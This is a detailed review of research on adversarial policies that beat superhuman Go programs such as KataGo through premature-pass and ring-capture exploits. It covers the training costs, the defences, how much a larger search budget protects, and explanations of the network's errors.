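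KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final owner of each point, let the adversary learn even from lost games. A curriculum of increasingly strong victims helps more. KataGo's developers publish networks from its entire training history, so Wang and colleagues could start with an early, weak one and move to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games.

The curriculum for the first attack had six stages, from a network about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training to the strongest one available. The curriculum for the second attack had 28 stages. The adversary first played ten progressively stronger networks and then the strongest, all without search. The victim's search budget then doubled at each stage, from 2 visits to 131,072. From the 2-visit stage onwards, the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games before moving on. Unlike the curriculum Timbers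 and colleagues used, this one varies the victim's network as well as its search budget, and it reaches much larger search budgets.

The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels per block, while the strongest victim's has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. One evaluation of the adversary's network takes about 1/48 as much computation. The adversary normally uses 600 visits per move. Giving it more did not improve its results against KataGo with 4,096 visits and may have made them slightly worse, which suggests that the attack depends little on deep look-ahead.

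The table compares the training costs. A GPU-day is one day of work by an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning.

| Program | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's computation | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary (first attack) | 20.4 | 0.13% | 91,800 |
| Cyclic adversary (second attack) | 2,223 | 14.0% | 1.01 million |
| KataGo, strongest network | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million |

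The cyclic adversary played fewer than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo but used 14 per cent as much computation, because every game at the end of its curriculum required KataGo to search heavily. An earlier version that had used 7.6 per cent as much computation as KataGo was nearly as successful. KataGo's total computation is a cautious estimate, extrapolated from the documented part of its training, so the true percentages may be lower.

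These compute figures assume that someone else has already done the compute-heavy work of training KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network without limit and practise against versions saved throughout its training. The same attack could take considerably more compute against a program whose owner published only the final version, or nothing at all.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It typically takes one corner and scatters stones in areas that KataGo controls. Most human players would consider those stones dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, while its scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring most of the much larger area around them.

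Wang and colleagues looked at 250 such games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value network always put its winning chance above 99.5 per cent, and it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own winning chance at 98.6 per cent, close to the true 98.8, so neural networks are well able to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo had rarely encountered similar positions in self-play.

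Much cruder opponents can exploit the same weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote one that plays random legal moves as near to the edge as it can, then passes as soon as passing would win. Playing White, it won 45 per cent of its games against the strongest network when that network played without search. The older network used at the start of the pass adversary's curriculum, also playing without search, lost every game to this opponent and to another that played random moves anywhere on the board. Most of these simple opponents' wins were due to White's komi. The trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned something beyond random play.

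The obvious objection to this attack is that it exploits a scoring rule, since human players would have given KataGo the win. Some critics suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned, or been configured, to play in this more human way.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. It has optional features for playing with humans, including one that encourages it to pass when a game seems decided, but they had switched these off. During training, KataGo plays under many randomly chosen rule sets and receives the current rules as input. The modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up at least as large a share of this training as any other set. Wu estimated the share at a few per cent, or between 10 and 20 per cent including sets with only minor differences.

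The reply is convincing that the wins were legitimate, because KataGo had the rules as input and still passed in a lost position. It is weaker evidence that KataGo misjudged the game in the usual sense, since KataGo did control the board and erred only in passing before it had secured its territory. A few visits of search also made the attack much less effective. If the research had stopped there, it would have been reasonable to call the result a quirk of computer scoring.

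### A defence, and a new opponent

Wang and colleagues therefore removed the weakness by hand. Their pass-alive defence stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, which is territory that no sequence of enemy moves could take away. It also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, so that it doesn't fill in its own points and lose them. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended version. Since the defence changes little besides passing, this confirms that the adversary had been winning through premature passes.

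The defence has modest drawbacks. The defended KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. It also keeps playing long after a game is decided, which would annoy a human opponent.

The rule written to remove one exploit also created another, which involves seki. In a seki, Black and White groups are locked together so that whoever plays there first loses stones, and both players should therefore leave it alone. KataGo normally passes instead, but the defended version may have no other legal move and has to play into the seki. In one published position, playing there turns a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5. Wang and colleagues found the flaw when they trained another adversary, this time starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. This adversary consistently set up such positions and beat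 the defended version, but it lost to ordinary KataGo.

The main attack on the defended KataGo, which again started from random weights, produced the cyclic adversary and exposed a more serious weakness. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the defended program when that program played without search. It also won all 1,000 games against the ordinary version, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the defence. It still wins most of its games when KataGo searches far more than it needs for superhuman play.

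### The cyclic attack, move by move

The adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a connected chain of stones that closes into a ring around other stones. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White.

White plays the opening poorly. Before move 10, KataGo already estimates its chance of winning at over 90 per cent, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.

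On move 20, White starts to build a small, square-shaped group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement this group is dead, because Black can surround it and White cannot make it safe. White plays most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to Black. The expert suspected that this helps White later, because Black becomes so strong in the centre that KataGo leaves many of White's moves there unanswered.

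As Black surrounds the small group, the black stones connect into a ring. From move 74, White uses its supposedly dead stones as part of a larger encirclement, and over more than 100 moves it closes in on the ring from outside. To capture the ring, White has to fill its liberties both inside and outside, and the white stones inside already occupy some of them.

Until White's move 189, Black has several straightforward moves that would save the ring and win the game by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might find one, but KataGo plays elsewhere. After move 189, the ring and the game are lost, although play continues for another 109 moves.

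KataGo's evaluations follow the same pattern in other games. It usually estimates its winning chances at above 99 per cent for most of the game, then reverses the estimate, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more gradually and are less extreme.

The adversary sometimes fails to carry out this plan. The expert studied ten games that the adversary lost, and all of them contained a ring or a group one stone short of a ring. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo rescue it. Some of these mistakes happened because A-MCTS-S assumed that KataGo would keep failing to respond to the danger, when KataGo's search was about to find the defence. A-MCTS-R chose the right move in those cases. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement. It may not have recognised the threat, since most of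 its moves were also ordinary ways of finishing a won game.

### How the adversary arrived at rings

The adversary learned to build rings without being programmed to. The team did not know about this weakness until after training, although Wu and others had noticed that Go programs sometimes misjudge such groups, which they considered rare. A published analysis of games from different stages of training shows how the strategy developed.

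Early on, the adversary mostly beat the weakest network in its curriculum, and the expert could not identify a consistent plan. By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently letting KataGo build a very large group with few liberties and surrounding it with single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo would often fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups safely, and the adversary would then capture everything. Most of these groups were not rings.

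This earlier trick worked well when KataGo played without search but almost never when it used 4,096 visits, probably because KataGo needed to look only a move or two ahead to see the capture. From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set traps that closed more moves before the capture.

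As the adversary improved against the strong networks, it got worse against the weakest one. The expert's explanation is that the weak network, like human beginners, plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and some of those moves happen to save the large group. A stronger network doesn't waste moves like this, so it leaves the group exposed.

### A player that beats KataGo and loses to novices

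To check that they had not simply trained a better Go player, Wang and colleagues had a novice among them play both adversaries. The novice beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and won overwhelmingly against the pass adversary.

They also let the public play the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. Lower kyu numbers mean stronger players. GNU Go, a traditional program that is very weak by current standards, ranks at 10 to 11 kyu on the same server.

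These results form a loop, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any novice, and a novice beat the adversary. The test against the novice was slightly unfair to the adversary, because the adversary's search used KataGo's policy network to predict human moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against some of KataGo's earlier networks.

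Wang and colleagues discuss an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, so that among very strong players the better one should beat everyone the weaker one beats. KataGo is a very strong player, yet it belongs to the non-transitive loop. The argument could still be right about games between two strong players, because the adversary isn't a strong player. But a developer who tests a program only against strong opponents would then never see this kind of failure.

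### Transfer to other programs

To test whether other programs of the same type share KataGo's weakness, Wang and colleagues played the cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent).

These rates are low, and the samples are too small to show which program is more vulnerable. The rates are still remarkable for a novice-level player, since even the best humans almost never beat either program at these settings. Both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, which is already superhuman.

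The adversary wins far more often against KataGo with even larger search budgets, so the victims' large budgets can't explain the low win rates. The other programs also have the weakness, since people who learned the cyclic strategy from the adversary's games have used it to beat both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Wang and colleagues attribute the adversary's difficulty against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo to its search, which still uses KataGo's policy network to predict replies and so keeps mispredicting these opponents' moves. The plan takes more than 150 moves, so the errors can add up. A human who understands the aim can adjust when the opponent does something unexpected.

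The adversary's network may also have adapted too closely to one victim. Similarly, as the pass adversary trained against KataGo's strongest network, its win rate against the older network at the start of its curriculum fell to about 22 per cent, although that network is weaker and loses to random moves. An adversary apparently learns how a particular opponent plays as well as the general weakness. One could separate the two explanations by letting the search use Leela Zero's policy network while leaving the adversary's own network unchanged. If the win rate rose sharply, the wrong predictions would be the main cause.

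## How much does a larger search budget protect?

A larger search budget helps KataGo against added stones, premature passes and ring captures, but by very different amounts. The pass adversary stops winning once KataGo uses 32 visits per move, while the cyclic adversary, which relies on ring captures, still wins most of its games when KataGo uses ten million. Success rates for added stones have been published only up to 50 visits. At that budget, the two-stone attack had weakened but still worked in most games.

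### Added stones

Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo at five search budgets, using the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. They counted only errors of at least 50 percentage points (η = 0.5). The table gives the percentage of games in which they found an adversarial state.

| KataGo's visits | Value, one stone | Value, up to two | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
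| 5 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

Search did little to protect KataGo up to 25 visits. The two-stone attack still found a losing move in every game, and it made KataGo misjudge who was winning in 17 of the 19 games. Success rates fell sharply above 25 visits. One-stone policy attacks succeeded in 15 games at 25 visits and in 4 at 50.

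One-stone policy attacks worked in all 19 games at 5 visits, but in only 16 without search. Lan and colleagues infer that a program with a very small search budget is even less robust than its network alone. Three extra games are weak evidence for this, and the success criteria may explain the difference. The attack skips any position that the victim already misplays before any stones are added. A small amount of search probably reduces the number of such positions, which leaves more for the attack to try.

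Adversarial states also took much more computation to find when KataGo used 50 visits. The value attack ran KataGo on an average of 1,016 positions per game without search and 76,426 with 50 visits, and each run at 50 visits took up to 50 times as much computation. The examiner's evaluations rose from 41 to 42,974 per game.

In their abstract, Lan and colleagues write that two added stones make KataGo with 50 visits play a losing move in 58 per cent of these games. But in their detailed results, 58 per cent is the figure for value attacks, in which KataGo misjudges the position. The figure for losing moves is 68 per cent, so the abstract understates the attack's success. Neither number is precise. Thirteen successes in 19 games are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 87 per cent. (This range and the later ones are exact 95 per cent confidence intervals.)

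Lan and colleagues consider 50 visits a strong setting because MuZero, a later DeepMind program, was already superhuman with that many. KataGo probably was not superhuman at 50 visits, since Wang and colleagues estimate that its 2022 network needs about 128 to surpass the best humans. It is therefore unclear how often added stones would work against KataGo at a clearly superhuman budget.

### Premature passes and rings

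Wang and colleagues tested their two adversaries at much larger search budgets. In the table, "exact model" marks the tests in which the adversary used A-MCTS-R instead of relying on KataGo's policy network.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | 100% of 160 games | 98–100% |
| Pass | 8 | 15% | |
| Pass, exact model | 8 | 88% | |
| Pass, exact model | 16 | 8% | |
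| Pass, with or without exact model | 32 | attack fails | |
| Cyclic | 1 | 100% of 1,000 games | 99.6–100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 96–98% |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% of 50 games | 69–91% |
| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% of 50 games | 58–84% |

Predicting KataGo's moves exactly made the pass adversary effective again when KataGo searched with 8 visits, but hardly helped at 16. Increasing the adversary's search budget didn't help either. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, reports that the exploit works only up to around 8 visits and that KataGo wins when it plays the game out to the end. The crude opponents that play random moves along the edge already fail at 4 visits.

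Search can easily catch premature passing. KataGo has to look only two moves ahead, at its own pass and the adversary's, to reach a finished game and score it by the rules.

Capturing a ring takes longer, and the cyclic adversary's win rate falls slowly as the search budget grows. The drop from 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits to 82 per cent at one million visits is too large to be chance. The further drop to 72 per cent is a difference of five games out of 50, which could easily be chance.

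In Elo terms, the adversary's lead over KataGo shrinks from about 620 points at 4,096 visits to about 165 at ten million, or roughly 40 points for each doubling of the budget. Against ordinary opponents, KataGo gained nearly 200 points per doubling between 1 and 512 visits. The comparison is rough because the two ranges don't overlap and the ten-million-visit figure is based on 50 games, but extra search seems to help KataGo much less against this adversary than against ordinary opponents.

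Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The sample games at this budget lasted 306 to 553 moves, according to *Cyclic attack*, another page of the project's website. KataGo made half of those moves, so one game at that speed would take 6 to 12 days. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth of this budget in its games against professionals.

Wang and colleagues split KataGo's search over 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 threads at ten million, so that the games would finish in a reasonable time. A search with more threads tends to play worse for the same number of visits, so KataGo might have done somewhat better with a slower, single-threaded search of ten million visits.

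The cyclic adversary needs little search of its own and did best with 128 to 600 visits. The team's Go expert, playing without computer assistance, also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, though the team gives no win rate for that budget.

### Does search improve KataGo's judgement?

These results don't yet prove that search helps KataGo recognise the attack. Wang and colleagues give three other reasons why an adversary might win less often as KataGo searches more. The adversary may predict KataGo's moves less accurately, it may face an opponent unlike the ones it trained against, or KataGo may form fewer rings. They compare the last case to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they dislike mushrooms, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

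An older version of the cyclic adversary, trained against budgets of up to 256 visits, won less often as KataGo's search budget grew. When it modelled KataGo's search exactly, it won all its games in the same test. Its win rate therefore fell because it predicted KataGo's play badly, and KataGo's judgement of rings had not improved enough to prevent these losses.

The fully trained adversary also lost games at one million visits because of bad predictions. It lost 9 of the 50 games, but in 5 of these it had trapped a ring and reached a won position before it blundered. Wang and colleagues took the last winning position from each of the five and let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search. It found the right move in two positions with 10 simulated visits, three with 100, four with 10,000 and all five with 100,000. Winning all five games would have raised its win rate from 82 to 92 per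 cent.

Partial simulation takes fairly little compute. An adversary that uses 600 visits and simulates 100 of KataGo's visits each time adds about 60,000 visits per move, compared with the million that KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues recommend this method for future attacks on programs that search heavily.

The same games suggest that KataGo wasn't avoiding rings. If all 41 of the adversary's wins came from capturing a ring, as its wins normally do, then it trapped a ring in at least 46 of the 50 games, and avoidance could explain at most four of KataGo's wins at this budget.

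The effect of an unfamiliar opponent is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues trained separate adversaries against an early KataGo network and against the strongest one. Across search budgets, each adversary did better against the network it had trained on. An adversary can therefore do worse merely because its opponent has changed. When the cyclic adversary faced an opponent using ten million visits, that was 76 times the largest budget in its training curriculum.

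Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo's judgement directly, without the adversary. Their Go expert selected ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. They then gave KataGo these positions with larger search budgets and checked which move it ranked first. They counted a move as inconclusive if it only postponed the decision, for example by making a threat that the opponent had to answer.

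| Visits | Right move | Inconclusive | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This is good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement, because the board is the same at every budget and no adversary has to predict anything. The improvement isn't perfectly steady. In one position, KataGo preferred the right move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000, and returned to the right one at 250,000.

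KataGo scored zero at 1,600 visits because the expert picked only games in which it had gone wrong. Its search is partly random, so it might have found a few of the right moves on a second try with the same budget, and some of its improvement at larger budgets may be luck. But luck should produce most of the improvement at once, whereas KataGo found only two right moves at 5,000 visits and was still improving at 500,000.

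He also chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear-cut and left out those with many possible delaying moves, which probably made the test easier than a typical game. The games came from the older adversary, which had never trained against more than 256 visits. The study shows that search helps, but eight out of ten is probably too optimistic for positions that the final adversary creates.

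### Deeper traps

Wang and colleagues checked whether the final adversary's traps are better hidden. They sampled 25 of the older adversary's wins against KataGo with less search, and 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits. In each game, they counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the ring's capture. The average was 6.36 moves for the older adversary and 8.36 for the final one. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 70 such comparisons.

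The final adversary may have learned to set deeper traps, but the difference could also arise because the sample contains only games that it won. KataGo with ten million visits probably escapes from the shallower traps, which leaves the deeper ones in the sample. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect must be small because the adversary wins about three quarters of the games, but it could be larger than they suggest. If KataGo escaped from exactly the shallowest 28 per cent of traps, and depths were roughly normally distributed, the average depth of the remaining traps would rise by about 1.3 moves, which is more than half of the difference they found.

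Six of the older adversary's 25 traps were only three moves deep, while all of the final adversary's were at least five. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo the six shallow positions with larger search budgets. It solved none at 5,000 visits, two at 50,000, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. It failed on the last one at one million visits and solved it at 2.5 million. Search can therefore need tens of thousands of visits or more to find a danger only three moves away.

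The hardest test used five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. Each position was again the last from which KataGo could have won. Wang and colleagues gave it one billion visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five. A search of that size would take about four days per move at ten million visits an hour, and is around a hundred times larger than the searches in typical tournaments between programs.

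Five positions are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Even if KataGo could solve half of all such positions with a billion visits, it would still fail on all five about 3 per cent of the time. The positions were also harder than average, because KataGo had already failed on them with a million visits. The five failures do show that a thousandfold increase in visits does not reliably correct the errors that remain at a million.

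### Training the adversary against search

A larger search budget may lower one adversary's win rate without making KataGo less exploitable, because a new adversary trained against that budget might do better. By the formula for exploitability, the cyclic adversary's results mean that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.95 at 4,096 visits and at least 0.44 at ten million, so the true values could be the same.

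The pass adversary had trained only against KataGo without search, so its failure at 32 visits doesn't show whether an adversary trained against 32 visits could still exploit KataGo's passing. Wang and colleagues' later training didn't test this, because their rule about passing blocked the exploit.

KataGo's apparent robustness at a given search budget depended heavily on how much training the cyclic adversary had received. After about 750 GPU-days of training, or 4.7 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won 64.6 per cent of its games against the version with the passing rule at 4,096 visits. After about 1,206 GPU-days, it won 94 per cent at the same search budget.

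In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note that the original cyclic adversary quickly learned to beat ordinary KataGo at higher budgets. But one of their own adversaries, playing against a KataGo network with extra defensive training, won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits and only 4 per cent at 4,096.

Search also protects KataGo by increasing the compute needed to train an adversary, since the compute for each training game grows in proportion to KataGo's visits. Playing a million training games against KataGo at ten million visits per move would be far beyond any ordinary research budget. An attacker can avoid most of this compute by training against KataGo with smaller search budgets and relying on the attack to work against larger ones, as Wang and colleagues did.

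### A new attacker for each budget

A cleaner experiment would train a new adversary against each search budget, with the same amount of training each time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Players can't see each other's hands, so Rubin's program generates many possible versions of the hidden cards, which Rubin calls worlds. It compares plans for its whole turn by simulating the opponent's reply in each world, then chooses the plan with the best average result.

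Rubin trained a separate attacker against each of three fixed programs. One was ByteRL, the competition's champion, which plays from its network without search. The other two were versions of Rubin's own program, one with 16 worlds and one with 64.

| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate at the end of training | Attacker's best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Rubin's program, 16 worlds | 61.9% | 65.0% |
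| Rubin's program, 64 worlds | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Rubin concludes that search made the program harder to exploit. The result suggests this, but ByteRL also has a different network, so the gap of 21 to 28 points may not be due to search alone. Isolating the effect of search would require attacking Rubin's own network with search switched off.

The program with 64 worlds was easier to exploit than the one with 16, but Rubin trained only one attacker against each, so the 7-point difference may just reflect how well each training run went. Adding worlds beyond about 32 didn't make the program play better either. Rubin did not attack the version used under competition conditions, which had up to 384 worlds, but expects it to be more exploitable than the versions tested.

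These results may not carry over to Go. Rubin's program plans as if it could see the hidden cards in each imagined world, so it can keep making the same kinds of mistakes no matter how many worlds it examines. In Go, both players see the whole board, and an unlimited search would find the right move.

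## Why does search fail to correct some of the network's errors?

An unlimited search would play Go perfectly, but a limited one depends on the network. The policy network influences which moves the search favours, and the value network evaluates the positions the search reaches. To correct an error, the search has to try the right moves and follow them far enough for the evaluation to change. It can fail at either step, and an adversary can learn to create positions where it fails.

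### Good moves that get no visits

The selection formula shows how long a good move with a tiny prior can wait. Take an invented position in which α = 1 and only two moves matter. The wrong move has a prior of 0.95 and an average value that stays at 0.60. The right move has a prior of 0.002 and a starting value of 0.50. After n visits, all to the wrong move, the scores are

- wrong move: 0.60 + 0.95 × √n / (1 + n)
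- right move: 0.50 + 0.002 × √n

After 1,000 visits, the wrong move still scores higher, at 0.630 to 0.563, and search first tries the right move only after about 3,400 visits. If the right move's prior were 0.02, search would try it after only about 100. The delay depends so strongly on the prior because the bonus has to make up a 0.10 difference in value but grows only with the square root of the number of visits.

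A single visit to the right move may not be enough to correct the error. If the value network also rates the position after that move at 0.50, the move's bonus halves after the first visit, and the search goes back to visiting other moves before it returns to this one. The table shows how many visits the whole search needs if the network keeps giving that rating.

| Prior of the right move | First visit after | Second visit after | Tenth visit after |
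|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97 | 255 | about 3,400 |
| 0.002 | 3,384 | about 11,800 | about 259,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million | about 4 million | about 100 million |

Now suppose the first visit shows that the right move is excellent, with a value of 0.90. The search switches to it immediately, but the program plays the most visited move, and the wrong move is already 3,384 visits ahead. With a budget of 5,000 visits, too few remain for the right move to catch up, so the program would still play the wrong one.

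KataGo's rule for untried moves would deduct about 0.195 from the position's average value instead of the 0.10 assumed here. A move with a prior of 0.002 would then wait even longer for its first visit, until after about 10,400 visits. KataGo made this kind of error when it failed to play E1 in Lan and colleagues' example.

### AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol

The search can neglect an opponent's reply in the same way, because it uses the same policy network to predict the opponent's moves. This may have contributed to AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their five-game match in March 2016. AlphaGo was an earlier DeepMind program that also combined policy and value networks with tree search. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, called Lee the best Go player of the previous decade. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 but lost the fourth game after Lee played an unexpected wedge,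 a move between two enemy stones, on move 78.

A contributor to the Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* reported that Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of the wedge below 1 in 10,000. The contributor assumed that this figure came from the policy network, and inferred that few of AlphaGo's earlier simulations had included the wedge. In the invented example, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.0001 after about a million visits, although AlphaGo's search differed in its details.

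The low prior can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when the wedge was already on the board. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's output was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87. AlphaGo had probably neglected the wedge before Lee played it, and it then misjudged the position for another eight moves. Lee was trying to play good Go and had not trained against a frozen copy of AlphaGo, so this kind of failure doesn't require an adversarial policy.

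### Every move looks like a winning move

In ring positions, the value network is the main reason search fails to correct the error. KataGo usually puts its winning chances above 99 per cent while its ring is in danger, so it already rates the losing moves almost as highly as possible and can't rate the saving move much higher. Pointing out the saving move, as Lan and colleagues did for their examiner, would therefore achieve little, because the search has to find that the other moves lose. The network's evaluations give little sign of this until the search reaches the capture or a position very close to it.

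Wang and colleagues measured how long the misjudgement lasts in games where KataGo used 4,096 visits. They calculated KataGo's prediction error at each turn as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A prediction of 50 per cent gives an error of 0.69, and 99 per cent confidence in the wrong winner gives an error of 4.6. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's error stayed high for most of the game and approached its normal self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

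This is consistent with estimates that reverse just before the capture, because play can continue long after the ring is gone. But in one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, instead of reversing just once. In a ko fight, the players take turns recapturing at the same spot and must play elsewhere in between.

Averaging delays the correction further. Suppose the search has examined 100 positions after a losing move, and ten of them show the captured ring. If the network values those ten at 0.01 and the other 90 at 0.99, the average is still 0.892. The search models the opponent as preferring positions that are bad for KataGo, so it sends more visits to the capture, but only gradually. Minimax search, the method of traditional chess programs, values a position by the best play for both sides, so it would lower the value to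 0.01 as soon as it found a capture that KataGo could not avoid.

### Trap states

Researchers knew about this weakness of MCTS long before KataGo. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied UCT, a form of MCTS that doesn't need a neural network. They call a position a level-k trap if a player has just made a move that lets the opponent force a win within k further moves, counting both sides. They found that such traps are common in chess. In about 12 per cent of 200 grandmaster games, the player to move after the 47th turn had a move available that led to a trap of level 5 or lower.

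They gave UCT as much computation as minimax needed to detect each trap and compared the values it assigned. These values range from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), so the trap move's value should be close to −1.

| Trap level | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

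At levels 5 and 7, UCT could hardly distinguish the losing move from its preferred one. Each row describes a single board, but a second experiment supports the pattern. Ramanujan and his co-authors started the search inside the trap, so that every visit examined it, and allowed ten times as many visits as minimax had needed. UCT then recognised the level-3 trap quickly, but its value for the deeper ones usually stayed above −0.15 because it was searching too deep in the wrong places. In the level-5 trap, nearly 70 per cent of its exploration went beyond the depth at which the opponent could already have won.

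Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps unlikely in Go, where the winner depends on territory across the whole board and games rarely end abruptly. Ring attacks are an exception, because the safety of one group decides the game. Since the game continues after a ring is lost, the loss is closer to what *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) calls a soft trap than to a trap in the strict sense. A soft trap leaves a player much worse off without ending the game. The study found soft traps throughout grandmaster chess, and also found that UCT, even with a good evaluation function, played chess worse than a shallow minimax search.

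AlphaZero later beat Stockfish at chess using MCTS. A well-trained network can therefore evidently guide the search around most traps, but traps remain dangerous in positions where the network is wrong.

The guarantee that an unlimited search finds the right move is weak in practice. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a proof that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs to find the right move grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. It also constructs abstract games, inspired by chess, in which searching more leads to worse decisions under a wide range of conditions. KataGo didn't show this pattern overall in ring positions, where it usually chose better moves with more visits.

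### Traps that close later

An adversary trained against an opponent that searches wins only with traps the search misses, so its training should favour deeper traps. This may be why the final adversary's traps were on average two moves deeper than those of the older cyclic adversary.

The depth of individual traps varied a lot, with standard deviations of 2.87 and 2.69 moves, so many later traps were no deeper than the earlier ones. The team's Go expert also found the later positions more complex, with a larger number of plausible moves, even if these were not part of the best sequence. A search has to divide its visits among all of these moves.

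If five moves looked equally good at every turn, a trap two moves deeper would involve 25 times as many lines of play. Trying every legal move is impractical beyond the first few turns. With 150 legal moves per turn, there are about 3.4 million sequences of three moves and about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ sequences of eight. KataGo's selective search normally avoids most of this work, but it needed more than a million visits to solve the hardest of the three-move traps, little better than an exhaustive search. Against deeper traps, even the billion-visit searches may have spread their visits over too many lines.

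### Why does the network misread rings?

The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by only one or two stones, so that the ring is complete in one position and broken in the other. In two of the pairs, one built by hand and one from a real game, the change did not affect the winner, the best moves, or which groups were safe, and it changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

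Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, and information about a distant part of a group has to pass through many layers. Wu suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. For example, if the total from the east is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the total passed to the west is four.

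This works for a chain with loose ends, even if it branches. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round and be added to itself. A ring with 10 liberties might then appear to have 20 after a second lap and 30 after a third, making it look much safer than it is. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already included. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, in which code that explores a set of connected points doesn't mark the ones it has visited, and so fails when the connections form a loop.

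Training does little to push the network towards the more complicated method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common in training, and a few layers can detect them. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so miscounting them has little effect on the network's results in self-play.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that it was broadly right, or at least that the main cause was a convolutional network with too few examples to learn from. The post's author doubted that it fully explained the errors, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. In his tests, the misreading disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the black stones still surrounded the white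 ones. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside.

The reply answers the objection, but it shows only that rings matter, not that the network counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues also suspect that KataGo misjudges some rings that are still one stone short. Both observations can be true if the missing stone is easy to add, because the search will then soon reach positions where the ring is complete.

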